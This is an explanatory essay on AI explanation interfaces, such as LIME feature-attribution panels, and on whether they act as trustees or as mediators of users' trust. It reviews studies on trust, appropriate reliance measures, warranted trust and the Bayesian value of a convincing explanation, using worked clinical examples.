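# Explanation interfaces as trustees and mediators of human trust in AI systems

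## What is an explanation interface, and what does it mean to trust one?

An explanation interface is the part of an AI product that presents reasons for the system's output. It can present them as highlighted words, a chart, a paragraph of text or a conversation in which the user asks follow-up questions. The underlying system is the AI model that produces the output. People want explanation interfaces because a doctor or a loan officer cannot check a large modern model's answer by reading its numerical parameters, of which there are often millions.

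The idea of an explanation interface is older than today's neural networks. Mycin, a 1970s program that advised doctors on bacterial infections, worked from explicit rules. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the explainers of the 1970s and 1980s aimed to put a program's internal goals and strategies into words. In such programs, the explanation came from the same rules that produced the answer. Many current interfaces have no such link to the model they explain, which causes much of the difficulty in trusting them.

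### A clinician, a model and a panel

Suppose a clinician is treating a patient with a fever and a rash. A diagnostic model takes in the patient's record and proposes dengue, one of several hundred diagnoses it can return. A panel next to the proposal shows a bar chart in which recent travel has the longest bar, followed by a low platelet count and then the rash. The clinician has to decide whether to treat for dengue, order another test, or go with a different diagnosis.

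A clinician could trust three different things: the single answer that this patient has dengue, the underlying system, and the panel. The clinician may think the system is good or bad at diagnosis regardless of today's answer. The panel is meant to show what influenced the model's answer, and it can do that badly even when the diagnosis is right. A clinician who already suspected dengue may accept the answer but think little of the model, while a colleague may respect the model but find the panel uninformative.

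In their influential review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See treat "what is to be trusted?" as one of the two basic questions about any case of trust. They use the term functional specificity for how far a person's trust attaches to a particular component rather than to the whole system. This specificity is often low. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, note that users cannot always distinguish between the different things they are trusting.

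Engineers also build explanation interfaces in different ways. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people judged loan applications, most of them with a panel explaining a model's advice. The panel combined five explanation methods, including one that scores each feature of the application, one that plots how a single feature shifts predictions in general, and one that finds the smallest change that would reverse the decision. In another version, an agent running on the language model GPT-4 chose among these methods and turned their results into prose, so the explanation people read had passed through both an explanation method and a second AI model.

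*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argues that developers should keep explanations separate from models, so that they can use the most accurate model and replace it later without changing how the explanations look. This is convenient for engineers, but it means that a hospital could install a new diagnostic model overnight and the clinician would see no sign of the change in the familiar bar chart.

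### How a panel arrives at its reasons

The bar chart is an example of feature attribution, an explanation that scores or highlights the parts of the input that influenced the output. A widely used method for producing one is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. LIME works without access to the underlying system's internals, as follows.

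1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognise. For a text these are words. For an image, as *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) describes, they are patches of neighbouring pixels. For the clinician's patient they are findings in the record.
2. Make many altered copies of the input, each with some of the parts missing.
3. Run every copy through the underlying system and note the output.
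4. Give more weight to the copies that stay close to the original.
5. Fit a simple model, typically a weighted sum, that reproduces those outputs from a list of which parts were present. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

In an invented example, the diagnostic model gives dengue a probability of 0.80 with the full record, 0.35 without the travel history, 0.60 without the platelet count, and 0.70 without the rash. A weighted sum fits all four results exactly if travel has a weight of 0.45, the platelet count 0.20 and the rash 0.10, plus a constant of 0.05. The panel shows those three weights as bars. A real run would use far more copies of the record, many with several findings missing at once, and the sum would fit only approximately.

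Ribeiro and colleagues write the procedure as a minimisation:

$$\min_{g \in G} \; \big[\, \Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \Pi_x) \,\big]$$

Here *f* is the underlying system, *x* is the case being explained and *g* is a candidate from the family *G* of simple models. The term Π<sub>x</sub> defines closeness to *x*, 𝓛 measures how badly *g* imitates *f* in that neighbourhood, and Ω penalises complexity, such as the number of features with non-zero weights. LIME picks the simple model with the lowest total. The clinician therefore sees the weights of *g*, a simple model fitted for this one patient, and not *f* itself. That model may not apply to the next patient. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that local explanations can be inconsistent, because a flexible model may use the same feature differently depending on what else is in the record.

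Two other forms of explanation are common. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would have proposed measles if the platelet count had been normal. A written explanation gives the reasons in sentences. Developers can generate one from the results of a method such as LIME or ask a language model to write it.

### Fidelity and plausibility

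Any of these explanations can be judged by two standards. Fidelity is how accurately the explanation represents what the underlying system computed, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. An explanation can meet one standard without meeting the other.

Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of a fairly faithful explanation that looks wrong. They trained a neural network to tell positive sentences from negative ones, and it correctly rated "This is not bad" as positive. LIME's explanation assigned positive weight to both "not" and "bad", and a reader who sees "bad" marked as a sign of approval will suspect a fault. But the network had responded to the two words in combination, so removing either one lowered the score. LIME's explanation was a weighted sum of individual words, which cannot represent a combination, so it divided the weight between them. Within that limit, the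 explanation accurately describes how the network behaved around that sentence.

The opposite case is probably more dangerous. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), participants judged whether reviews were genuine or deceptive, with advice from a model. One group also saw written explanations, which the researchers obtained by asking ChatGPT to explain in under 50 words why a review was genuine or why it was deceptive. The prompt included the verdict but no information about how the advising model had reached it, so an explanation could be fluent and sensible yet unrelated to the model's computation. The same method could have produced an equally fluent explanation for the other verdict.

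He and colleagues found a hint that users may absorb less from a more fluent interface. They asked participants which three features mattered most and compared the answers with the ranking from SHAP, the feature-scoring method in their panel. People who used the GPT-4 version matched that ranking significantly less well than people who used the plain dashboard. Because SHAP is itself an explanation method, this comparison measures how well users absorbed the panel's content, but not how well they understood the loan model.

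### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The definition of trust that researchers cite most comes from a study of workplaces, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). Mayer and colleagues define trust as the willingness of one party, the trustor, to be vulnerable to the actions of another, the trustee. The trustor expects the trustee to do something that matters to the trustor, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not monitoring is possible. The trustee's perceived ability, benevolence (wishing the trustor well) and integrity (keeping to principles the trustor accepts) all contribute to trust. They also insist that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete unless it specifies what the trustee is being trusted to do.

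That addition matters for the clinician, who needs the model to name the right disease and the panel to show what actually led the model to its answer. Ability means accuracy for the model and fidelity for the panel. The clinician may trust the panel itself, which makes it a trustee, or may use it to decide how far to trust the model, which makes it a mediator.

Under the 1995 definition, either of them may not qualify as a trustee, because it covers only parties whom the trustor perceives as acting with a will of their own. In Mayer and colleagues' example, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Lee and See loosen this condition by defining trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help achieve a person's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. They also replace the three qualities with ones that suit a machine: how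 well it performs, how its process works and what its designers intended it to do. Research on AI has largely followed them.

The two definitions also differ in that one treats trust as a willingness and the other as an attitude. *Trust Us*, a paper that compares them, reconciles the two by proposing that a person's willingness results from weighing their attitude against the perceived risk. The clinician can therefore hold the same opinion of the diagnostic model throughout and still be willing to follow it for a mild rash but not for suspected sepsis.

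Trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, but *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the literature also uses the word for the trustor's impression of that property. It is more useful to keep the word for the property and call the impression "perceived trustworthiness", because harm occurs when the two differ. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See describe a failure of calibration on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew relied on a malfunctioning navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground.

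Explanations can change how trustworthy an AI seems without changing how trustworthy it is. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists used AI to help mark arousals, which are brief disturbances in recorded sleep. On average, they rated their trust in the AI at 7.3 without explanations and 8.8 with them, and their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4. The study interprets this as a strong sign of misplaced trust. The concern is reasonable, but whether 8.8 is too high depends on how often the AI was right, which the ratings don't measure.

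Reliance, finally, is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever one thinks of the system. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best choice available. Attitude and action are only moderately related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's own ratings of how far they relied on an AI correlated with how often they followed its advice at r = 0.425, which leaves about 82% of the variation in behaviour unaccounted for. Some researchers therefore avoid questionnaires. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), citing their unreliability and bias, instead measures "demonstrated trust" through reliance. This avoids the faults of self-report, but it would count the bank customer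 as someone who trusts the adviser.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

A hospital wants appropriate reliance, in which the clinician follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures of appropriate reliance that later studies have used. Both require the person to answer alone, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer.

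Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, among those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the person kept their own answer, among those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. Ten invented decisions by the clinician illustrate the calculation.

| Patient | Clinician's first answer | Model's answer | Clinician's final answer | Counts towards |
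|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | neither |
| 2 | right | right | right | neither |
| 3 | wrong | right | right | RAIR (switched) |
| 4 | wrong | right | right | RAIR (switched) |
| 5 | wrong | right | wrong | RAIR (did not switch) |
| 6 | wrong | right | wrong | RAIR (did not switch) |
| 7 | right | wrong | right | RSR (held firm) |
| 8 | right | wrong | right | RSR (held firm) |
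| 9 | right | wrong | wrong | RSR (gave way) |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | neither |

Four patients count towards RAIR, and the clinician switched to the model's answer for two of them, so RAIR is 2/4, or 50%. Three count towards RSR, and the clinician kept their initial answer for two, so RSR is 2/3, or about 67%. Patients 1 and 2 count towards neither measure because the clinician and the model agreed from the start, so we can't tell from the final answer whether the clinician relied on the model or on their own judgment.

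Accuracy alone would not show most of this. The clinician gets six out of ten answers right, up from five without help. A clinician who copied the model every time would also get six right, but with a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only when the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The clinician only matches the model's score, so this case narrowly fails to qualify.

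Patient 10 illustrates a limit of the measures. Schemmer and colleagues studied a choice between two labels, so a person and an AI who were both wrong must have given the same answer. With several hundred possible diagnoses, the clinician and the model can disagree and both be wrong, and neither measure counts what the clinician does next. Terms also differ between studies, which can mislead anyone comparing them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, shows that switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is called "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

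Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with advice from a classifier. Half of them saw LIME highlights on the words that had influenced the classifier. RAIR was 29.6% without the highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference right at the usual threshold of statistical significance. RSR did not differ significantly between the two groups. Average trust in the AI was 4.45 without the highlights and 4.40 with them, on a seven-point questionnaire.

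## What are the trustee and mediator roles, and where do they come from?

The trustee and mediator roles come from information systems research, which studies how people and organisations use computing. Söllner, Hoffmann and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Understanding the Formation of Trust in IT Artifacts* that the field had mainly studied trust between people, with technology as the channel between them. When someone bought a camera online, for example, researchers wanted to know whether the buyer trusted the seller. The website is the mediator in this case, and its designers succeed if the buyer comes to see the seller as trustworthy.

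Other technology helps its user directly, for example by recommending a camera. The user must then decide whether to trust the technology itself, which makes it the trustee. Söllner and colleagues thought this was becoming more common as software automated more tasks, and they doubted that the lessons from web shops would apply to it.

They presented both roles but modelled only the trustee role. Later research on explanation interfaces adopted both, although the mediator role had no model or measurements of its own.

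### The trustee model

Earlier researchers had often measured trust in software by ability, benevolence and integrity, the qualities that Mayer and colleagues proposed for people. They justified this with experiments suggesting that people respond to computers much as they do to each other. Söllner and colleagues objected that a benevolent trustee must be able to choose whether to look after the trustor's interests, and that software following predefined rules can't choose. They also cited a brain-imaging study in which deciding whether to trust a human activated different regions than deciding whether to trust a human-like avatar. But the same study found that people trusted the two to a similar degree, which weakens that evidence.

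Söllner and colleagues instead used performance, process and purpose, the qualities that Lee and See describe for machines. They kept benevolence in their model, but as a quality of the designers. They admit that they cannot prove from their data that this foundation is better than the other.

Söllner, Hoffmann and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Theory of Explanation and Prediction for the Formation of Trust*, had already tried out the approach on 102 students. For the 2012 study they gave 284 business students a mobile app for organising events. The app suggested friends to invite, recommended events and reminded users when to leave. The students spent about 25 minutes on four set tasks and then filled in a questionnaire.

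Trust questionnaires typically ask about trust in several wordings, on the assumption that a person's trust causes all of the answers. Söllner and colleagues instead asked about eleven "indicators", their term for things that might build trust, such as whether the app is reliable and whether users can control who sees their data. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each indicator contributes to its dimension (performance, process or purpose) and how much each dimension contributes to trust, which they measured separately with a few ordinary trust questions.

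The dimension weights were 0.233 for performance, 0.337 for process and 0.356 for purpose. Together the three dimensions accounted for 67.3% of the variance in trust. Part of this high figure may come from the method, since the same students answered all of the questions in one sitting. Söllner and colleagues checked for this, but their check would detect a problem only if a single factor dominated the answers.

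### Applying the roles to explanation interfaces

*Transparency and Trust in Human-AI-Interaction* (Meske and Bunde, 2020) applies both roles to explanation interfaces. In its version of the mediator role, the AI system replaces the seller as the trustee.

A shopping website carries what the seller decides to tell the buyer, and the buyer can hold the seller to it. With a diagnostic model, the mediator produces the message as well as carrying it, because the model doesn't decide what to tell the user. A separate method such as LIME builds the bar chart by probing the model from outside.

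The trustee is different too, because a diagnostic model, unlike a seller, can't be honest or dishonest. Meske and Bunde quote Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust, but their mediator role makes more sense under Lee and See's definition, which allows the trustee to be a machine.

To show how explanations might work in practice, Meske and Bunde trained two neural networks to detect malaria in microscope images of blood cells. Half of their 27,558 images showed infected cells. A convolutional neural network, a design suited to images, classified about 96% of cells correctly, while a simpler multi-layer perceptron classified about 70% correctly. LIME then marked the two most relevant regions of an image, in green if they supported the classification and in red if they counted against it. They limited it to two regions because images with more highlighting were hard to interpret.

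The convolutional network's highlights mostly made sense, though they often mixed suspicious areas with unremarkable ones. The perceptron's highlights often fell on irrelevant areas, even when it had classified the cell correctly. For both networks, LIME frequently highlighted the black border around the cell, which should not affect the diagnosis.

A physician who sees a highlighted border can't tell from the picture alone whether the classifier uses the border or LIME has misdescribed the classifier. If LIME is wrong, the physician should trust the explanation less. If the classifier does use the border, the physician should trust the classifier less, and the explanation has worked as a mediator by lowering that trust. This fits poorly with Meske and Bunde's research question, which was how explanations can increase trust.

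Meske and Bunde tested no users, and they say the physician in their discussion is fictitious, so their study offers no evidence of what physicians would conclude. They concluded that an explanation alone is not enough for a user to judge whether an AI is trustworthy, and suggested displaying the predicted class and the model's confidence next to the explanation.

### Do understandability and predictability build trust?

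Meske and Bunde argue that explanations can support trust especially by making an AI system more understandable and predictable. Both qualities are process indicators in the 2012 model. Understandability is the user's sense of knowing how the system works, and predictability is the user's sense that they can foresee what it will do next. The claim is plausible, but these two had the lowest weights of the five process indicators in the 2012 data (0.211 and 0.152).

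Multiplying each indicator's weight by the weight of its dimension gives a rough comparison across all eleven.

| Indicator | Dimension | Weight within dimension | Multiplied by dimension weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized data usage (the app uses data only as expected) | purpose | 0.593 | 0.21 |
| Reliability | performance | 0.718 | 0.17 |
| Faith (the user can rely on the app in future) | purpose | 0.374 | 0.13 |
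| Confidentiality (the user controls who sees the data) | process | 0.371 | 0.13 |
| User authenticity (nobody else can act in the user's name) | process | 0.340 | 0.11 |
| Data integrity (nobody can alter the data unnoticed) | process | 0.316 | 0.11 |
| Designer benevolence | purpose | 0.253 | 0.09 |
| Understandability | process | 0.211 | 0.07 |
| Predictability | process | 0.152 | 0.05 |
| Responsibility (the app has the functions the user needs) | performance | 0.211 | 0.05 |
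| Information accuracy | performance | 0.209 | 0.05 |

Reliability has a value of 0.17, more than understandability (about 0.07) and predictability (about 0.05) combined. Most of the larger values concern the user's data.

This calculation is only a rough guide. The weights describe how the students' answers varied together, and the study did not test whether trust changed when the app was made easier or harder to understand. Each weight also depends on which other indicators are in the model. All the students had heard a presentation on how the app works, so their ratings of its understandability may have varied little. They had also used the app for less than half an hour, and Söllner and colleagues note that the importance of each dimension may change as people get to know a system.

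It is even harder to apply the result to explanations. An event-planning app holds a lot of personal data, and its users can often see whether it works, whereas a clinician often can't see whether a diagnosis is right. Information accuracy also scores only 0.05 in the table, but it would be wrong to infer that accuracy hardly matters in a diagnostic model. The 2012 figures therefore don't refute Meske and Bunde's claim, but the framework they borrowed gives it little support.

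The two papers are also inconsistent about where "authorized data usage" belongs. Söllner and colleagues list it under both process and purpose in their text, but count it only under purpose in their results. Meske and Bunde list it among six process indicators, then refer to "these five" and leave it out of their discussion. Because it has the largest value in the table, moving it to process would change the process weights, possibly including those for understandability and predictability.

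Söllner and colleagues suggested that an app should explain how it keeps data confidential and limits how the data is used, and that a human or a human-like avatar should deliver the explanation. Users would then learn how the app handles their data, but not why it recommended a particular event.

### Two meanings of "mediator"

In the role described so far, a mediator is a thing that stands between a person and whatever that person may come to trust. In statistics, a mediator is a measured variable that carries part of the effect of one variable on another. The two are easy to confuse because their diagrams have the same shape:

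- **Mediator as a role:** clinician → panel → diagnostic model. The clinician consults the panel in order to judge the model.
- **Statistical mediator:** panel shown or hidden → feeling of understanding → trust rating. Each arrow stands for an effect of one variable on the next.

The panel is in the middle of the first diagram but at the start of the second. The middle of the second diagram is a mental state of the user, which researchers measure with a questionnaire.

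*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports a statistical mediation of this kind. The study examined whether explanations written by a language model help people with the charts that explanation methods produce. Its analysis of 128 participants split the effect of the written explanations on trust into two parts:

$$c = c' + a \times b$$

Here *c* is the total effect of the explanations on trust, *a* is their effect on how well people felt they understood, *b* is the association between that feeling and trust, and *c′* is the remaining effect on trust. The indirect effect, *a* × *b*, was 0.239 (95% confidence interval 0.115 to 0.380). The direct effect, *c′*, was 0.016 and not distinguishable from zero. Perceived understanding therefore accounted for almost all of the effect.

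This supports Meske and Bunde's claim about understandability better than the 2012 weights do. But the researchers varied only the explanations, so *b* is still a correlation, and a participant who simply liked the text might have rated both understanding and trust highly. People can also feel that they understand a chart when they don't. The study measured trust in the charts, so it is evidence about the panel as a trustee but provides little evidence about trust in the model behind it.

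A study could combine the two meanings by measuring trust in the panel and trust in the model separately, then testing whether trust in the panel statistically mediates the panel's effect on trust in the model. A positive result would still not prove that people had used the panel to judge the model. They might have found the panel attractive and simply extended that good impression to the model.

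### Trust in the provider

Both diagrams leave out the organisation that provides the system. A clinician might trust a diagnostic model because a respected hospital developed it, whatever the panel shows. Söllner, Hoffmann and Leimeister (2015) studied several trustees at once in *Why different trust relationships matter for information systems users*. They borrowed the idea of a "network of trust" from Muir, who used it for control systems such as those in nuclear power plants. Their network had four trustees from the user's point of view: the system, its provider, the Internet and the community of Internet users. In their experiment, 173 students tried an event-planning app called Meet-U and answered a questionnaire.

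Trust in the provider had an effect of 0.460 on the students' intention to use the app, not far below the 0.529 for trust in the app itself. The provider's effect was entirely indirect, so it is also an example of statistical mediation along more than one path. Trust in the provider had a total effect of 0.632 on trust in the app and 0.474 on how useful the app seemed. Those two variables in turn had direct effects of 0.336 and 0.523 on the intention to use it. Multiplying along each path and adding the results gives the total:

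$$0.632 \times 0.336 + 0.474 \times 0.523 \approx 0.212 + 0.248 = 0.460$$

A study that tested only direct effects on intention would have missed the provider's influence. However, the numbers come from one questionnaire, and the direction of each arrow is an assumption of the model. The provider was also unusual because the researchers filled that role, so the students were rating people who had just given them a presentation.

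Students who trusted the Internet more also tended to trust the provider and other Internet users more, but the direct path from trust in the Internet to trust in the app was close to zero (−0.020). Söllner and colleagues suggest that trust in an environment extends to the people in it but not to the technology. If they are right, researchers can't assume that trust in an explanation interface will extend to the underlying system just because both appear on the same screen.

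A later study also found that people distinguish a system from its provider. Söllner (2020), in *Same Same But Different?*, surveyed 234 students while a European university introduced a new information system. Their trust in the system correlated only weakly with their trust in its provider. Trust in the system was important for use, while trust in the provider strongly influenced loyalty.

In early work on explanation interfaces, before the two roles had names, researchers mixed these trustees together. *Trust Building with Explanation Interfaces* (Pu and Chen, 2006) studied recommenders for online shops and described trust as a long-term relationship between a user and the organisation that the recommender represents. That makes the interface a mediator in the original, web-shop sense, but the experiment mostly measured what people thought of the interface itself.

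In that experiment, 72 people chose a notebook computer or a digital camera from 25 products, using a different interface for each. One interface listed the products with a "why" note comparing each to the most popular one. The other grouped the products under headings that described a trade-off, such as a lower price and a faster processor but a heavier weight. On a five-point scale, people rated the grouped version's competence at 3.31 and the list's at 2.75. They also reported a stronger intention to return to the grouped version, at 3.27 against 2.67. They took about 2.6 minutes to choose with either version.

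The competence questions asked whether people felt comfortable using the interface and could compare products efficiently. People could rate a good layout highly on both without trusting the shop. In an earlier survey of 53 people, Pu and Chen had found that those who thought a recommender competent were more inclined to return to it, but not necessarily to buy from the site. These respondents wanted to compare prices elsewhere and cared about security, reputation and delivery. Their answers were predictions of their own behavior, but suggest that trust in the interface did not carry over to the seller.

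*Trust-inspiring explanation interfaces for recommender systems* (Pu and Chen, 2007) treats the ability to explain as part of a recommender's trustworthiness. This is reasonable for a shop, where the explanation compares product prices and weights that a buyer can check. It works less well for a neural network with a separate explanation method, because either can fail while the other works.

### A follow-up with users

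Meske and Bunde ended their malaria paper by calling for an evaluation of the adapted framework, and they later ran an experiment with users. For *Design Principles for User Interfaces in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (2022), they designed a tool to help social media moderators find hate speech. In the experiment, 180 people used a version that highlighted the words most relevant to the classification, and another 180 used a version without highlights.

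Average trust was 3.39 without highlights and 3.94 with them, a moderate effect (r = 0.36). The highlights also made the task feel much easier, with perceived effort falling from 3.56 to 2.51 (r = 0.57). People's ratings of their own understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.92 (r = 0.21), the smallest of the four effects measured. Meske and Bunde did not test whether understanding statistically mediated the effect on trust, and the drop in effort could also have contributed to that effect.

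The experiment does not separate the two roles, because all three trust questions were about "the user interface". One was whether people could trust the interface to carry out hate speech detection faithfully, though the classifier does the detection. Someone who trusted the classifier and someone who only liked the highlights could have given the same answer.

It is also unclear whether the extra trust was a good thing. The classifier caught only about 64% of the hate speech in its test data, and the study measured people's opinions of the tool, not how well they moderated with it.

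Research on trust in AI has paid little attention to theories of this kind. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2024), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, reviewed 1,156 articles and found mostly exploratory work, with few theoretical models suited to particular contexts. They excluded studies that measured trust in anything other than the AI, such as its provider. That criterion might also exclude a study of trust in an explanation panel alone.

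Some newer experiments make finer distinctions. *When AI Persuades* (2026), for instance, separates trust ratings based on the explanation from those based on prior knowledge or on trust in the AI. To test the two roles properly, researchers would need to ask people about the interface and the underlying system separately, and change the quality of one while keeping the other the same.

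## When does an explanation justify trust in the system behind it?

A questionnaire can show that people trust a system more after seeing an explanation, but not whether that trust is justified. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for justified trust, and they disagree about whether an explanation can satisfy them.

### Trust that depends on the system

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that people always trust a system to do something in particular, such as diagnose correctly or not discriminate by race. The paper calls this a contract. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it, and a person trusts the system if they believe it can and accept the risk of being wrong. Without risk there is no trust to measure, so asking people whether they trust a model with a trivial task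 reveals little.

Trust is warranted, in their terms, if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a well-funded developer produces both an accurate model and a polished interface. A clinician who trusts the model because the interface is impressive would trust a bad model behind the same interface just as much. The clinician's trust is therefore unwarranted, even though this model is accurate.

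The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure trust, change the model's real quality, and measure trust again. They could, for example, handicap the model or replace it with one that is always right. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted. An explanation panel acting as a mediator has difficulty passing this test, because a worse model would have to produce visibly worse explanations. In the deceptive-review experiment, ChatGPT wrote explanations from the verdict alone, so the text would have read just as well if the advising model had been guessing.

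Warranted trust has two possible sources. One is the system's reasoning, which can produce intrinsic trust, much as patients may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. Intrinsic trust requires that the person understands the system's true reasoning and that it matches what they already consider good reasoning. An explanation panel that does not accurately reflect the system's reasoning fails the first condition. The second fails when a layperson sees a small decision tree for an expert task, because they can follow every branch without knowing whether it is sensible. A clinician is better able to judge the reasoning, even without a complete theory of the disease. It can be enough to know that the number of commas in a patient's notes should not affect the diagnosis.

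Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, like trust in a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues describe it as trust in the evaluation, which can use expert opinion, results from real use, or test sets.

They also give an example of what an explanation can add to a record of accuracy. A credit-scoring model that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question looks useless. But if an explanation shows that the model does better for some groups of applicants than for others, a loan officer can tell when to follow it, even though its overall accuracy has not changed.

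### Reading an explanation as a form of monitoring

The causal test does not show how much trust is appropriate. If a model's accuracy improves from 60% to 70% and a clinician's confidence in it rises from 95% to 99%, the clinician is responding to the model's quality but is far too confident both times. Ferrario and Loi (2022) raise this objection in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* and require justification as well as causation.

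They also define trust as relying on a system with little or no monitoring. An explanation therefore fosters trust only if it justifies the belief that the system is trustworthy and this belief causes the person to monitor the system less.

Ferrario and Loi describe four physicians to show that a person's belief in a model doesn't always determine whether they monitor it. The first has used a model for a long time, studied its errors, and stopped checking it for good reason. A more careful colleague thinks the model is useful but still checks it. An enthusiast has stopped checking because the software is easy to use, and a newcomer with no opinion of the model checks everything. Only the first physician has the kind of trust that explanations are supposed to foster.

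They doubt that explanations can meet either condition for the physician. Testing is better evidence of reliability, and an opaque model that has succeeded on many varied cases deserves more confidence than an explainable one tested on a few. Explanations may help engineers find faults during development, but the engineers can then test the improved model without them. Reading an explanation is also a form of monitoring.

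In their example, a dermatologist and a model disagree about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The model is more accurate on average than doctors as experienced as the dermatologist, so the dermatologist hesitates to overrule it. A highlighting method then shows that the pixels that most influenced the model's answer lie far from the lesion, and the dermatologist rejects the answer. The explanation is useful because it gives the dermatologist a reason not to trust the model in this case.

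Ferrario and Loi argue that the patient trusts the doctor and the model as a pair, and that explanations can benefit the patient by making the pair more reliable. The public can trust medical AI partly because doctors do not trust it completely. Large test sets for particular pairs of doctor and model are hard to produce, and patients would be unlikely to see the results, so explainability can serve as a rough substitute for such testing.

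*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* argues that explanations help only if people examine them critically, but someone who already trusts a system has put questions about its reliability out of mind. One person can't easily do both, so the paper suggests having some people examine the explanations and others trust the system.

Both arguments depend heavily on how they define trust. If trust is an attitude, as Lee and See propose, a clinician can trust a model and still read its panel. Monitoring also comes in degrees. A clinician who finds the panel convincing might skip an expensive confirmatory test, replacing a slow check with a quick one. Whether skipping the test is justified depends on how much more often the model is right when the panel is convincing.

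### Aiming for trustworthiness

In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) argue that developers should aim primarily for trustworthiness rather than trust. Several experiments have found that explanations have no effect on trust or reduce it, although many papers assume they increase it. Kästner and colleagues suggest three reasons: a person may already trust the system fully, may not understand the explanation, or may learn from it that the system has a problem, in which case the explanation has been useful.

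They define a system as trustworthy to a person in a given context if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing that it does. Trustworthiness therefore depends partly on the person. A cancer-detection system might be trustworthy to an engineer who understands it in detail, but not to the engineer's friend, an oncologist who has no insight into it. An accurate explanation could give the oncologist the justification they lack. This would make the system more trustworthy to the oncologist even if they remained suspicious, because the definition doesn't require them to believe that the system works, only that they would be justified in believing it.

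Kästner and colleagues give three reasons for putting trustworthiness before trust. Designers control how a system works and what evidence comes with it, whereas trust also depends on advertising, past experience and the opinions of friends. Whether or not anyone trusts it, a trustworthy system will usually have better consequences than an untrustworthy one, such as a racist system for assessing defendants. And trust in a faulty system is likely to collapse when the faults appear. The second reason is the weakest, since a good diagnostic model helps no patients if every clinician ignores it. Kästner and colleagues accept that a system should ideally be both trustworthy and trusted.

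Kästner and colleagues' definition can conflict with Jacovi and colleagues' causal test. Suppose the diagnostic model works well and the clinician has good reason to think the explanation panel is faithful, but the panel is unrelated to the model. Kästner and colleagues tie justification to the reasons a person has, so the clinician's belief could be justified and the model trustworthy. Under the causal test, trust based on that panel is unwarranted because a worse model could produce the same panel. The causal test is more useful to a hospital that may replace its model overnight.

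Kästner and colleagues leave open which explanations can justify a belief that a system works. Probability theory provides part of the answer.

### How much a convincing explanation is worth

In an invented example, a diagnostic model is right for 70% of patients. A clinician reads the explanation panel for every patient and finds it convincing in 90% of the cases where the model is right and 45% of those where it is wrong.

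Out of 1,000 patients, the model is right for 700, and the panel convinces the clinician for 630 of them. The model is wrong for 300, and the panel still convinces for 135. That makes 765 convincing explanations, of which 630 accompany a right answer. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something in light of new evidence, expresses the same calculation:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{convincing}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.70}{0.90 \times 0.70 + 0.45 \times 0.30} = \frac{0.630}{0.765} \approx 0.82$$

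A convincing explanation therefore raises the chance that the model is right from 70% to 82%. The other 235 patients get unconvincing explanations, and the model is right for only 70 of them, or 30%.

Now suppose the clinician working alone is right 60% of the time, independently of the model and the panel. The clinician follows the model when the panel is convincing and otherwise relies on their own diagnosis. This gives 630 right answers from the model and 141 from the clinician (60% of 235), for an accuracy of 77%, compared with 70% from always following the model.

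The panel has not improved the model. The 77% describes the clinician and the model together, the pair that Ferrario and Loi want patients to consider. The 82% and the 30% average to 70% when weighted by how often each occurs. An explanation can justify more trust in some answers only if its absence or weakness justifies less trust in others. If a panel raises trust every time, at least some of that increase is unjustified.

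The benefit comes from the difference between 90% and 45%, as two other panels illustrate.

| Panel | Convincing when model is right | Convincing when model is wrong | Chance model is right if convincing | Chance model is right if unconvincing | Accuracy if clinician follows only convincing explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 90% | 45% | 82% | 30% | 77% |
| Half the explanations unrelated to the model | 90% | 67.5% | 76% | 42% | 73% |
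| Equally convincing in all cases | 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% | 69% |

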